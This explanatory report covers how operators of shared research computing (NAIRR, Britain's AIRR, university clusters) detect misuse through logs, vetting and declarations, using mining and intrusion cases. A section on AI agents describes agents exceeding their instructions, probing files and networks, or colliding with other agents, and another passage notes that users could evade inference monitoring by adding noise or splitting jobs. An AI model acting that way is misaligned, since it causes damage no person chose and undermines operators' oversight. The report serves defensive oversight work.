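# Monitoring shared research computing for misuse while keeping it open to researchers

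## How shared research computing works and what its operators can see

Shared research computing lets researchers share machines that few of them could buy alone. A university may run a cluster (a group of linked computers) for its staff and students. A government may fund time on several large clusters for a whole country, or a public body may give researchers credits to spend at a commercial cloud. This report calls each such service a facility. A facility's operator is the staff and institution that run it and can see and limit its use. A compute provider is anyone who supplies computing power to others, including commercial clouds.

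Many of these facilities now run AI work. Training a model means using data to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output; inference means running the finished model. Both require huge numbers of multiplications and additions, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), do these calculations in parallel. An Nvidia A100, a common chip in academic clusters, can perform at most about 312 trillion FLOP a second in the 16-bit arithmetic typical of AI training, or up to 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, though real jobs reach only a fraction of that.

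Operators who want to notice misuse start with records the facility already produces, mostly for accounting, planning and repair. What they can learn from those records depends a good deal on which ones exist and who holds them.

### From application to accelerator

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is one public route to AI computing in the United States. It connects researchers with machines at federally funded centres and with services from private companies. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. A radiology researcher at an American university might, for example, apply for time to train a model that detects disease in medical images.

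To apply for NAIRR Pilot resources, a researcher writes a proposal of under three pages. According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026), she describes her scientific goal and timetable, names the models, software and datasets she plans to use, and calculates the GPU-hours and storage she needs. She also declares any restrictions on code or data, such as export controls or rules on patient records, and lists every team member, including students, with their affiliation and role. The NAIRR Pilot (2025) asks applicants to use only institutional email addresses, which ties each application to a university or employer.

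At least two reviewers read the proposal, and a committee then matches the project to a machine. Every resource provider, including companies, has a seat on that committee, so people outside NSF may see the proposal. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask not to be visible to the other partners. The pilot's website gives the public less detail, listing the lead researcher and some information about the award.

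If she succeeds, the programme grants her project an amount of computing time, called an allocation. The committee may have changed the amount she asked for, and she has to use the allocation within 12 months. Both the programme and the centre that hosts the machine hold this figure, and the centre has to subtract her use from it.

The hosting centre then sets up her account on the machine, which takes one to three weeks. The account links a username to a person, a project and an institution, but the people on a project can change. ACCESS, the NSF-funded programme that allocates many of the same machines, lets a project's lead ask to add users later and delegate that task to a colleague. Some people who run jobs may therefore not have been named in the proposal that the reviewers read.

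To work, she connects from her desk to a login node, a shared computer on which users copy data, edit files and submit jobs. The centre typically records the time, username and network address of each connection. Operators watch this machine because one careless user can slow it down for everybody, and they can notice quite specific behaviour. In its *Fair usage* rules, CLAAUDIA, the team that runs the AI Cloud cluster at Aalborg University in Denmark, mentions a growing number of people who log in through a remote extension of the VS Code editor, and asks users not to run AI coding assistants on the login node. The staff presumably learned this while looking for the cause of slowdowns.

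She submits the training run as a job, which is a script together with a request for a certain number of GPUs for a certain number of hours. The scheduler (Slurm, at Aalborg and many other sites) holds the job in a queue until machines are free and then assigns them. Scheduling requires the account, the hardware requested and the start and end times, so the scheduler's log is usually the best single record of who used which hardware. The script may reveal little, since it often only launches a program whose code is in the user's own directory. To stop people from tying up idle GPUs, Aalborg wants jobs to run unattended and does not allow interactive sessions, in which a user reserves a GPU and types commands now and then. As a result, most work there starts from a written script, which an operator can at least review later.

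While the job runs, the machines record telemetry: power draw, memory use, traffic between nodes (the single computers that make up the cluster), and how busy each accelerator is. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined such records at commercial providers, drawing on interviews and the companies' published privacy policies. It found that providers already collect power and network figures to keep the service healthy, and that some collect finer measurements from each accelerator. Commercial services are typically designed so that the provider cannot retain or inspect code, data or training settings. Research clusters often lack this protection. Administrators with full rights over the shared storage can usually open the files on it, and what stops them is policy and professional habit.

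NAIRR also requires researchers to submit progress reports and make their results openly available, so operators can compare these with the usage log after a job has finished. A commercial cloud provider seldom has a customer's published results to compare.

### Who holds the records at three kinds of facility

Who holds the records of users' activity depends on who runs the machines. The table shows the usual arrangement, though individual facilities differ.

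| Record | University cluster | National programme | Commercial cloud on research credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the work | Often informal; a supervisor or department knows it | Programme office, reviewers and matched providers | The body that grants the credits; the cloud company if it took part in the matching |
| Identity of the user | The university, from staff and student records | Programme, hosting centre and home institution | Home institution and granting body; the cloud company holds a customer account |
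| Jobs and hardware used | Cluster staff | Hosting centre | Cloud company, as billing data |
| Telemetry | Cluster staff | Hosting centre | Cloud company |
| Code and data | University storage, within administrators' reach | Hosting centre's storage, likewise | Under the customer's control |

At a university, one institution holds nearly all the records, and its staff can ask researchers about their work in person. But it may have no written statement of what the work is for. A national programme has that statement but keeps it in a different office from the machine logs. The records are most divided when researchers use cloud credits. Microsoft, for example, offered the NAIRR pilot $20 million of credits on its Azure cloud. When a researcher spends them, Microsoft holds her usage records, while the programme receives her progress reports. The participating companies also change. In January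 2026, Dahan listed Azure, IBM and its partners, and Voltage Park as available, and Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia's DGX Cloud as paused.

These types also overlap. Georgia Tech houses a new machine called Nexus, but at least 90% of its capacity goes to researchers across the country through peer-reviewed applications, according to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer*. Georgia Tech's staff will hold job records for many people the university has never employed or taught.

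NAIRR is changing in ways that could affect who holds which records. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026) and is now moving into NSF's lasting infrastructure. NSF says it has supported more than 800 research projects, with over 25 private-sector partners. On 1 September 2026, NSF announced an operations center for NAIRR, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Mann Bruch, 2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years and the pilot's reach at about 900, a figure that combines research teams and educators. The center's tasks include coordinating the providers and building a single national portal, which could bring applications and awards into one place. Nothing in the announced tasks would move job logs or telemetry there, so those will probably stay with the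 centers and companies that own the machines.

The new arrangement is not fully settled. NAIRR still had no permanent status in law when MeriTalk covered the announcement, although senators had reintroduced a bill earlier in the year. The name is also changing. *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, 2026), a University of California San Diego article from November, expands the initials as "National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing".

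Britain's counterpart is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which began with £250 million and two supercomputers, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. Its users come from universities, industry and the public sector. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports on the government's first official evaluation, published in November 2026. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. Capacity met demand during the study period, but the evaluators already saw signs of strain as more allocations were made, particularly to start-ups. The government has promised to expand the programme twentyfold by 2030. *A decisive shift to power British AI*, a June 2026 release from the science and technology department (DSIT), commits £750 million to a national AI supercomputer due in 2030. Vedomosti's *Британия вложит 750 млн фунтов в национальный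 суперкомпьютер для ИИ* (2026) reports that it will be in Edinburgh and that another machine, Zenith, is already at Cambridge.

Even perfect monitoring of national machines would miss most academic computing, though. In a survey of British compute users that Salmon also describes, almost half worked on local or private clusters, and national facilities accounted for just under a third of academic use. The survey probably over-represents people who already use national facilities, so their true share may be lower.

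### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues give the most developed account of how a compute provider might use its position. They wrote about commercial clouds and regulation, and they present their scheme as a conceptual model that still needs work. Their main case was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The four roles they describe do not depend on that order and can also be used to sort tasks at research facilities.

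Security means protecting the machines and what is on them, such as model weights (the trained parameters), training data and confidential files. Providers secure the buildings, hardware and network, while customers secure their own accounts and software. Heim and colleagues judge that good practice on both sides holds off opportunistic attackers but is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed groups.

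Record keeping means collecting and storing information about customers and their use of the machines. It requires no active checking. It is meant to show how AI computing is developing overall, connect usage with real people and organisations, and let investigators work out afterwards who did what. Heim and colleagues rate it highly feasible because providers already do most of it.

Verification means checking that customers are who they claim to be and that their jobs match what they declared. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably verify identity, and can probably recognise very large training and inference runs from records they already have. Providers cannot currently check which data went into a model, or which model is running, without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier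 work.

Enforcement means limiting or removing access. A provider can slow a workload or stop one job while leaving the account open. Heim and colleagues distinguish enforcement from verification because a provider may act on information from elsewhere, such as a police request, and because a violation it finds may call for a response other than cutting access. They treat reporting to a government as a duty separate from both.

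Research facilities already do some of this under other names. The National Research Platform's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which governs a shared American research system, states that users who violate it may lose access and that the operator will report illegal activity to the authorities. CLAAUDIA's staff at Aalborg take a gentler approach, contacting the user to learn more and generally not canceling a job without permission unless it endangers the platform.

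### Where research facilities part from the commercial model

Heim and colleagues had in mind the small number of large companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time. They expected frontier training in 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of accelerators at once, so a provider could ignore the vast majority of workloads as too small and look closely at the rest. This filter would catch nothing on NAIRR's own machines. The largest federally supported GPU system on Dahan's list has 800 GPUs of two types, and the largest with newer Nvidia chips has 608. Any misuse on these machines would therefore be among the workloads that Heim and colleagues proposed to ignore.

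That traffic comes from a great many small users. One of Dahan's sample requests is for a course of 150 students, mostly new to the tools, who each need a large GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks, or 3,000 GPU-hours in total. CLAAUDIA expects and welcomes the odd jobs that beginners run, and describes much of the work on its cluster as learning by doing. Privacy law also matters more with small users, because laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals much more than companies. Heim and colleagues call their focus on corporations a simplification for this reason, and a university cannot make the same simplification.

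A research facility does, however, often know what the work is supposed to be. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers collect declarations of intended use from large customers and compare them with the activity they observe on the machines. NAIRR has such a declaration before anyone logs in, including a calculation of the hours needed. How much this helps varies by programme. ACCESS (2026) asks for a public overview of three or four sentences, along with keywords, fields of science and a CV, and approves most requests in under 24 hours; only its largest projects require a ten-page proposal and a panel review. Three sentences about protein modelling would be consistent with a wide range of jobs. Research plans also change, and a mismatch between proposal and job often means only that the first idea did not work.

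Heim and colleagues worry that when a company owns its data centres, the developer and the provider may have reason to collude because they are part of the same firm. A university cluster has a mild version of this problem, since the operator and the user share an employer, which has an interest in the user's grants and reputation.

These facilities exist to give more people access to computing. NAIRR promises access regardless of the size of an applicant's institution or its sources of funding, and only a few of its machines require US citizenship. In August 2026 NSF announced a further $100 million for regional hubs with the same purpose, and in Britain DSIT gave 160,000 GPU-hours on AIRR to projects from a weekend hackathon (*New backing for open-source AI builders*). Heim and colleagues note that added requirements can shut out smaller and poorer organisations, and list this among the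 challenges their scheme has to manage. The harm is more direct for a research facility, because the people most likely to give up at an extra form or an unexplained delay are the ones the programme was set up to reach.

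## Deciding which kinds of misuse to look for

An operator who watches for anything unusual will spend most of the time questioning honest researchers, because much of the work a research facility exists to support is unusual. A written list of the kinds of misuse to look for narrows the search. For each entry, the operator needs to know what harm the misuse would cause, which records might show it, and what legitimate work produces the same records. A risk indicator is a sign in those records that makes a defined kind of misuse more likely without proving it.

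*Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (Jakobsche and Ciorba, 2024) suggests three questions for organising the search on high-performance computing (HPC) systems, the large clusters that research facilities run. The questions are whether a program resembles what the user or research group normally runs, whether it resembles what people normally run for the purpose of that allocation, and whether it resembles something that should not run on the system at all. Comparing a program with the user's past requires a history, which a new student does not have. Comparing it with the project requires a decent description of the project. A list of forbidden programs works from the first day, but it catches only what somebody has thought to include.

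### A working list

| Misuse | Harm | Trace it may leave | Innocent activity with the same trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen account | An intruder can read or damage research files and reach other sites | Logins from new addresses; programs the user has never run; connections onward to other centres | Travel, a new laptop, a change of research topic |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Electricity and machine time go to private gain while others wait | Steady full load with little data read or written; contact with outside mining servers | Long simulations; approved research or teaching on cryptocurrencies |
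| Work outside the approved project | The work takes time that reviewers gave to something else | Programs or job sizes that do not fit the proposal | A first idea that failed; a trial run for the next proposal; a beginner practising |
| Use by a barred party | People whom the law or a funder excludes gain computing power | An affiliation that does not check out; logins from an unexpected country | A researcher abroad; a private network that hides the user's location |
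| Unreported large training run | A capable model appears without the checks that a report would have set off | Many accelerators busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between nodes | Approved training; a physics or climate simulation of similar size |
| Harmful biological or cyber work | Rare, but possibly severe for people outside the facility | Often nothing distinctive; sometimes a telling dataset or scans of outside systems | Vaccine and drug design; defensive security research |
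| AI agent that exceeds its instructions | Damage, cost or intrusion that no person chose | Bursts of jobs; attempts to open files or reach networks outside the task | Automated parameter searches; a badly configured script |

Even an accurate alert can flag permitted work. The University of Michigan's *Do not use U-M resources for cryptocurrency mining* (2018) bans mining except in faculty-approved research and coursework, so staff who find mining software must still check whether faculty approved it.

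The entries also overlap. When a user suddenly runs completely different programs within the same allocation, Jakobsche and Ciorba take this as a sign of work outside the project's purpose or of stolen credentials. These call for different first steps, because a researcher who has changed topic can explain the change by email, but someone who has stolen the account may also be reading the user's email.

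The list should also reflect how much computing the machine can do. A cluster of 800 A100s has about as many GPUs as the largest federally supported system in NAIRR. Each A100 can perform at most about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a training job that runs on all 800 at 40% of peak speed performs 800 × 1.1 × 10^18 × 0.4, or about 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP an hour. At that rate, the job would take about 33 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the general reporting threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110, but only 12 days to reach the order's threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. For such a cluster, a large undeclared biology model is a more realistic concern than secret training of a frontier model, which the operator can put near the bottom of the list unless the cluster might be supplying one part of a larger run.

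### Documented cases and how operators noticed them

Cryptocurrency mining has a long public record at research facilities. Mining is the computation that earns people new units of a cryptocurrency, and it is most profitable when somebody else pays for the hardware and electricity. In 2014 someone at Harvard University mined Dogecoin, a currency similar to Bitcoin, on the university's Odyssey cluster. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation* quotes an email to users from James Cuff, the assistant dean for research computing. He wrote that the operation was "consuming significant resources" to enter a mining contest, and that the person had permanently lost access to all of Harvard's research computing. A Harvard biologist who invested in Dogecoin guessed that many days of mining could have earned hundreds of dollars, perhaps thousands.

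Cuff and his colleagues declined to comment, and the newspaper did not report how they had noticed the misuse. Heavy use may have alerted them, given his remark about resources, but the remark could equally describe what staff found after a tip-off.

Accounts of the Russian case disagree about which machines were involved. In February 2018, news broke that Russian officials had arrested scientists at the Federal Nuclear Center in Sarov, a closed city, for mining cryptocurrency at work. *Russia Arrests Nuclear Scientists Who Used a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (Morris, 2018) cites a BBC report that the scientists had used a supercomputer that was supposed to stay offline. Connecting it to the internet triggered a warning in the centre's security department. *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (Meduza, 2019) cites the court's press service,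 which said that Andrey Rybkin and two coworkers had mined on unused work computers through the institute's local network. *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (The Moscow Times, 2019) refers to a supercomputer, but also reports that, according to court materials, the mining took place mostly at night, on unused computers, between May and September 2017, and cost the centre $17,700. Rybkin was sentenced to three years and three months in a penal colony.

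A research cluster can copy little from either version. Night-time work on idle machines sounds suspicious in an office, but a scheduler starts jobs at any hour, and Aalborg's operators want jobs to run unattended. An internet connection is a very strong sign of misuse when the machine should have none, but it is almost no evidence on a cluster that researchers reach over the internet every day.

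Mining can also go on for months, as it did in an incident that CERN's *Computer Security* describes. Attackers took over dozens of servers at one of the outside sites that process data from the Large Hadron Collider and used them for mining. They may have made a five-digit sum in dollars, while the site paid for the electricity and lost computing time for physics.

The intrusions into European supercomputers in May 2020 began with stolen accounts. In *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), Dieter Kranzlmüller of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) in Bavaria said that hackers had apparently hijacked user accounts, moved from local computers to the supercomputer, and then moved from centre to centre. They could do this because many researchers hold accounts at several centres and move between them with SSH keys, files that stand in for a typed password. Davenport, who led the response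 at the University of Bath, points out in *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers* (2026) that an administrator cannot find out whether a user has properly protected the private half of a key on another machine.

The operators of ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer at Edinburgh, learned of an intrusion from its manufacturer, Cray/HPE. *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020) explains that Cray/HPE recognised traces of an exploit that another site had warned it about. Davenport traces the warning from the Jülich centre in Germany to Cray's German branch, then to its British branch and finally to ARCHER.

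The University of Bath heard about the incident late on 11 May, in a forwarded email with what Davenport calls a weak subject line. The next day its staff discovered that one account had onward access to Balena, the university's cluster, though they saw no sign yet that anyone had gained administrator rights. By the afternoon of 13 May they believed the intruders had compromised Balena, and they took it offline. Meanwhile, their messages about the incident had been going to spam folders.

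Another site then sent Bath a description of two files that the intruders had left behind. One was probably a toolkit for altering log files. Most risk indicators come from logs, and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to edit the login history that would have exposed the stolen account. Operators therefore need a copy of that history on a separate machine.

At least one centre, the Swiss national supercomputing centre CSCS, said it had detected malicious activity itself and suspended outside access, according to SecurityWeek. In its statement, CSCS did not explain what its staff had seen.

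Nobody has settled what the intruders wanted, even though the operators had proof of an intrusion and help from national security agencies. The security team at EGI, a federation of European research computing sites, issued an alert about a group targeting academic data centres for mining. The alert covered two incidents that might not have been related. EGI (2020) also stated publicly that mining malware had affected some facilities. The University of Edinburgh, however, said that reports of mining on ARCHER were incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Davenport suspects that the mining may have been camouflage. He also writes that people without access to classified information still do not know how the attack worked.

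The repairs were disruptive for everyone else. ARCHER was down from 11 to 21 May, and every user had to reset a password and upload a new key. Simpson and colleagues counted 2,476 self-service requests that month, compared with 226 in April.

In the cases where the trigger is public, staff reacted to a warning from another site or to a forbidden network connection. None of the accounts mentions a tool that recognised misuse from power draw or GPU load. Such tools may still be useful, since newspapers do not report cases where staff notice a student's mining on a usage graph and tell the student to stop. But the 2020 cases are a good reason to join the mailing lists on which operators warn each other, and to read them. This takes little effort and requires no extra monitoring of researchers.

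### AI agents as users

An AI agent is a program in which a model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a command line. On a shared cluster, it will usually work through a person's account, so the scheduler records that person's name on every job the agent submits. Unless someone has restricted the agent, it can open the same files and use the same keys as that person.

Agents can cause harm well beyond the machines they run on. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, in the autumn of 2025. In its report on the case, Anthropic calls it the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. People deliberately misused the agent in that case, but an agent can also go further than its user asked.

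To an operator, an agent that exceeds its instructions looks much like a stolen account. The user's habits change abruptly, new programs appear, and the account starts probing for access. But the login is genuine, so a stricter identity check would not help, and the account's owner may not know what is happening. The same signs can also come from an agent doing exactly what the researcher asked, only faster than she could, and this is becoming more common. Whether an agent has exceeded its instructions depends on what they were, and they are in a prompt or configuration file that the facility has no routine reason to read.

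Goemans and colleagues list measures that would make this easier to judge, including boundaries on what an agent may access and a unique identifier for each agent. A research facility could do something similar with its existing tools by giving agents a separate account under the user's name, with access only to the project's files and a small allocation of GPU-hours. Staff could then tell the agent's jobs from the researcher's, and an attempt to open another group's files would stand out more.

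Separate accounts work only if researchers use them, and many researchers now rely on coding assistants that fall somewhere between a text editor and an agent. Requiring researchers to register all of these assistants would mostly produce paperwork. It seems more sensible to require a separate account only when an agent can submit jobs or connect to outside systems without a person approving each step.

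Different users' agents may also affect one another. Goemans and colleagues warn that groups of agents can fail through conflict, collusion or poor coordination in ways that testing a single agent would not reveal. For example, two agents on a cluster could keep resubmitting jobs because each has filled the storage the other needs. The operator would see many failed jobs from two users, even though neither researcher had done anything wrong.

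### A job's pattern and its purpose

Machine records can show roughly what type of job is running and how big it is, but they seldom show what it is for. Cryptocurrency mining is the easiest misuse on the list to identify, partly because its purpose hardly matters. Running a mining program is itself a violation unless it is part of approved research or teaching. But in biological and cyber work, legitimate and harmful users may run the same program.

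Suppose two people fine-tune the same openly available protein model, each training it a little further on a small, specialised dataset. One wants to design a vaccine and the other has a harmful aim. The model has 650 million parameters, and each user trains it on 80 million tokens (amino acids in protein sequences), counting repeated passes over the data. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so each job needs 6 × (6.5 × 10^8) × (8 × 10^7), or about 3 × 10^17 FLOP. One A100 running at 40% of its peak speed finishes either job in about 42 minutes.

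Suppose the scheduler logs two jobs on one GPU, each lasting under an hour. They run the same program and differ only in their input data and in what each user means to do with the result. Their power draw and memory use look much the same, because the chip is doing the same arithmetic on data of the same shape. Examining the program would not separate them either. Jakobsche and Ciorba identify software by comparing program files with known ones, and their method would correctly give both jobs the same label. They note that users often change the input data without changing the program.

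The two traces will not match perfectly, but the gap may mean little, because new inputs and background noise from the system can change how the same program uses a machine. If one job needs more memory than the other, the most likely reason is that its proteins are longer.

A rule from probability makes the problem plainer. The odds that a job is misuse, after someone has seen its trace, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

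(chance that misuse leaves the trace) ÷ (chance that legitimate work leaves the trace)

For the protein jobs the ratio is about 1, so if we estimated that one such job in 100,000 was harmful, the telemetry would not change that estimate. If contact with a known mining server were 1,000 times likelier from a miner than from anyone else, seeing it would raise the chance that a job is mining from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. These figures are invented, but they show why a facility can reasonably set an alarm for mining servers and should not set one for protein models.

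Ignoring small jobs does not solve the problem. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved a model's performance as much as a thousandfold increase in initial training compute would have. A short fine-tuning job may therefore matter more than its size suggests, though it may also be a student's homework.

Looking for weaknesses in software with an AI model can involve a lot of inference, which might make harmful cyber work easier to spot. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether providers could detect such work during inference from the general usage data they already collect, and whether any such method would still work if users added noise to their jobs or split them across accounts.

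About a year later, Goemans and colleagues accept that watching for unusual amounts of inference could work in principle for tasks that are prone to misuse and benefit from a lot of computing. But they are unsure whether such misuse needs, and will keep needing, enough inference for a cloud provider to notice. One difficulty is that extra inference can make up for a smaller model. In one experiment they cite, a model with about 4 billion parameters used a new inference technique to match larger reasoning models, so a determined user may not need an especially large or conspicuous system.

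A surge of inference would be easier to see on a research cluster than on a commercial cloud, because the cluster is much smaller, but it would also be harder to interpret. People who study reasoning models routinely run large amounts of inference, and so do people who look for software flaws in order to fix them. An example of this defensive work is Google's Big Sleep, which Goemans and colleagues describe as the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown vulnerability.

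Goemans and colleagues think signals are more promising in combination. If an automated content check flagged possible danger and inference use jumped at the same time, a provider might have grounds to inspect selected logs, unless the activity fitted a verified user's legitimate purposes. They expect that checking content might require advances in confidential computing when customers rent hardware and run their own models, as most users of a research facility do. Confidential computing uses hardware protection to hide a user's code and data from the operator. Goemans and colleagues also question whether monitoring at the necessary scale would be legal or commercially workable.

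A facility that cannot check content can still apply the other half of that test, because it often knows who the user is and what the work is supposed to be. In the protein example, a supervisor who knows the vaccine project can briefly explain the job. In the second user's case, staff would have to notice that nobody can explain the job.

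## Vetting people and projects before they get access

Vetting ties each account to a person and an institution, so the operator knows whom to ask for an explanation when a job looks odd. It also leaves a description of the work that staff can later compare with the jobs. The application is a good time to collect this information, because the researcher is already describing her work and has a reason to answer questions. Vetting will not show whether she is honest, since a careful liar can write a good proposal. Intruders can also use the accounts of real researchers who would pass any check, as those who reached Europe's supercomputers in 2020 apparently did.

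### From identity to review date

Staff save time by checking identity first, so that reviewers don't read proposals from fictitious applicants. Legal screening can wait until after the review of purpose, because staff need to know what the project involves and who is taking part to tell which rules apply.

A university has already checked most academic users' identities to enrol or pay them, so the facility only needs to confirm that the university still vouches for them. An institutional email address is fairly weak evidence of this, because it shows only that someone controls the mailbox, and some mailboxes stay open long after their owners leave. A login through the university's sign-on system is better evidence, because access ends when the university closes the account. For a large project, staff can also ask the supervisor to confirm the application, using contact details from the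 university's website instead of those on the form.

Start-ups now use facilities such as Britain's AIRR, but their founders don't come through a university's enrolment process as students do. To vet them, an operator can borrow from know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a business to verify who its customers are and often what they want the service for. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts these rules from banking to computing. Its possible checks include proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number, the names of directors, and the birth date, nationality and home address of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25% of it. Egan and Heim expect companies to have this information ready because banks already ask for it. A facility would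 gain little by asking a doctoral student for as much.

Reviewers usually read a project's stated purpose to judge the quality of the science. For monitoring, they also need to ask whether staff could recognise the project's jobs from the description, which is easier if it names a model, a dataset and a usual number of GPUs. Egan and Heim also want compute providers to compare statements of purpose with usage, but they concede that such statements are hard to verify, partly because training and inference can both use a lot of computing. The statement is still useful because staff can ask about a specific mismatch if one appears later.

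Egan and Heim propose that providers in the United States check applicants against the Treasury's list of specially designated nationals, with whom Americans may do almost no business, and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. A confirmed match on the Treasury's list will normally end the application. A match on the Entity List, which includes several Chinese universities, should go to the institution's export-control office. That list governs exports of goods, software and technology, and someone who runs her own code on a machine in the United States might not receive any of these.

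Most matches will be mistakes. Suppose a facility screens 10,000 users, two of whom are on a list. The software finds both, but it also flags 1% of everyone else because their names resemble a listed name. Staff then have about 102 people to check, about 100 of whom are not on the list. Checking a date of birth or an affiliation should settle most of these cases within minutes. Staff should do this before delaying anyone's account, because the delays would otherwise fall mainly on people who share a common name with someone on the list.

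Besides budgeting computing time, an allocation limits what anyone can do with the account, including someone who steals it. An A100 can perform about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per hour at peak speed, so 2,000 hours at 40% of peak comes to 2,000 × 1.1 × 10^18 × 0.4, or about 9 × 10^20 FLOP. That is less than 1% of the 10^23 FLOP threshold above which the revoked Executive Order 14110 would have required a report on a biological model. If a team cannot predict its needs, the operator can release 500 hours at first and the rest after the team sends a short progress note.

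Every approval also needs an expiry date, because students graduate, projects change, and supervisors who could have explained a job move to other universities. Before renewing an approval, staff need to find out who has joined or left and whether the project description is still accurate. New members should go through the same identity and legal checks as the original team, preferably on the day they join.

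### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is an American non-profit that gives outside researchers free use of a computing cluster for work on machine learning safety. Under its policy as of November 2025, CAIS vets projects closely and then leaves researchers fairly free.

Researchers may work only on projects that CAIS staff have approved in advance. A new project needs a new application, even from a team that already has access. Work that mainly makes models more capable is out of scope, including work that improves safety only as a result of improving capability. Anyone who uses the cluster for work outside the approved directions faces temporary or permanent suspension.

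A project's lead researcher can at first add up to four collaborators without approval from CAIS staff, which is convenient for the team but means they get access on the lead's word. Staff must approve any more. The policy has no rules on identity checks, legal lists or declaring sensitive work in advance. CAIS may cover these elsewhere, for example in its application form, but an operator using the policy as a template would need to add them.

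CAIS sets no limit on the GPUs or GPU-hours that an approved project can use, so a thief on its cluster would never run out of hours, whereas one on a NAIRR machine eventually would. However, no CAIS job can run for more than 48 hours unless staff agree, and the scheduler gives lower priority to jobs that ask for many GPUs. The time limit is useful because it brings researchers with long runs to the staff before they start, but it does not stop a determined user, because a training program can save its progress and continue in the next job.

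Trainees and other early-career researchers typically get limited access. They may use only two sets of machines, labelled "single" and "interactive", under conditions otherwise similar to everyone else's. Someone with no publication record can therefore start work without persuading a committee that she deserves a large share of the cluster. Vetting elsewhere could follow the same principle, with light checks for accounts that can do little and closer checks when users ask for more.

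The reviews take place around early February, June and October, just after the deadlines of three large machine-learning conferences. At each review, the lead researcher must send an update or the project loses access. Applicants can ask for access until the next review or the one after it, so an approval lasts one or two four-month periods. When deciding whether to extend access, CAIS considers the strength of the proposal and what the team has produced on the cluster so far. An unlucky project with no results could look much like one that has been using its cluster time for something else, so it would help if reviewers also asked for a description of failed experiments.

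The research CAIS chooses to support also affects what counts as suspicious on its cluster. It especially wants to support work on adversarial robustness, in which researchers attack models to learn how they fail. A program that sends thousands of hostile prompts to a language model would be unusual on most clusters, but an alarm for such programs on CAIS's cluster would mainly flag the researchers CAIS most wants to help.

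### Declaring sensitive work in advance

Facilities can avoid many false alarms if researchers tell them beforehand which parts of a project will look suspicious. For example, a team that red-teams a language model, attacking it with permission to find its weaknesses, may ask it for malicious code or instructions for a poison thousands of times a night. Malware analysts keep collections of real malicious programs, which any antivirus scan of the storage will find.

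A declaration is a short supplement to the proposal that describes what staff are likely to see. Egan and Heim propose a similar comparison of declared and observed use, but they had broad patterns in mind, such as a customer that declared it would only run a model but seems to be training one. A research facility can ask for more detail. The table shows what a team might write if it planned to train a model to recognise malware.

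| What to declare | Example entry | Alert that staff can check against it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Lead researcher, and a colleague who can answer when she is away | Any alert on the project |
| Accounts | Three named users, plus a separate account for one AI agent | Sensitive files opened from another account |
| Programs and data | Names and versions of the software; digital fingerprints of the malware files | Antivirus warning about stored files |
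| Size and timing | Up to 8 GPUs for up to 20 hours, from March to June | Unusually large or late jobs |
| Network | One download from a named archive, then no outside connections | Scans or traffic to unknown addresses |
| Containment | Samples stay in one restricted folder; nobody runs them on the cluster | A program starting from that folder |
| End date | 30 June, when the team deletes the samples | The same activity in September |

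For a red-teaming project, the declaration should also name the target model and its owner. If a company hosts the model, the team should attach the company's permission. The team should list the kinds of harmful requests it plans to make, because a usable answer about a pathogen creates a different problem from an insult. The team should also state who will read the answers, where it will store them, and whom it will tell if an answer is dangerous.

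The entries need to be specific enough that staff can check alerts against them. If the antivirus scan finds malware in the declared folder and the file fingerprints match those the team declared, staff can record this and move on without contacting anyone. If the same account starts connecting to hundreds of outside addresses, the declaration makes the alert more serious, because the team wrote that this would not happen. A job that uses 16 GPUs instead of the declared 8 falls between these two cases, and the most likely explanation is a conference deadline.

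Project declarations can reduce the number of alerts that staff need to investigate closely. Suppose a facility gets 50 malware alerts a year. One is real misuse, and 40 of the others come from declared projects and match their declarations. Staff can set those 40 aside and focus on the remaining ten, which include the real misuse. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the misuse is not hidden inside a declared project.

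That assumption will sometimes be wrong. Someone with bad intentions could declare a red-teaming project as cover, and an intruder who takes over an analyst's account could have their activity mistaken for the analyst's declared work. Declared projects should therefore still be monitored. Before approving a sensitive project, staff should also ask someone outside the team, such as a head of department or a biosafety officer, to confirm that the project exists and belongs to the team.

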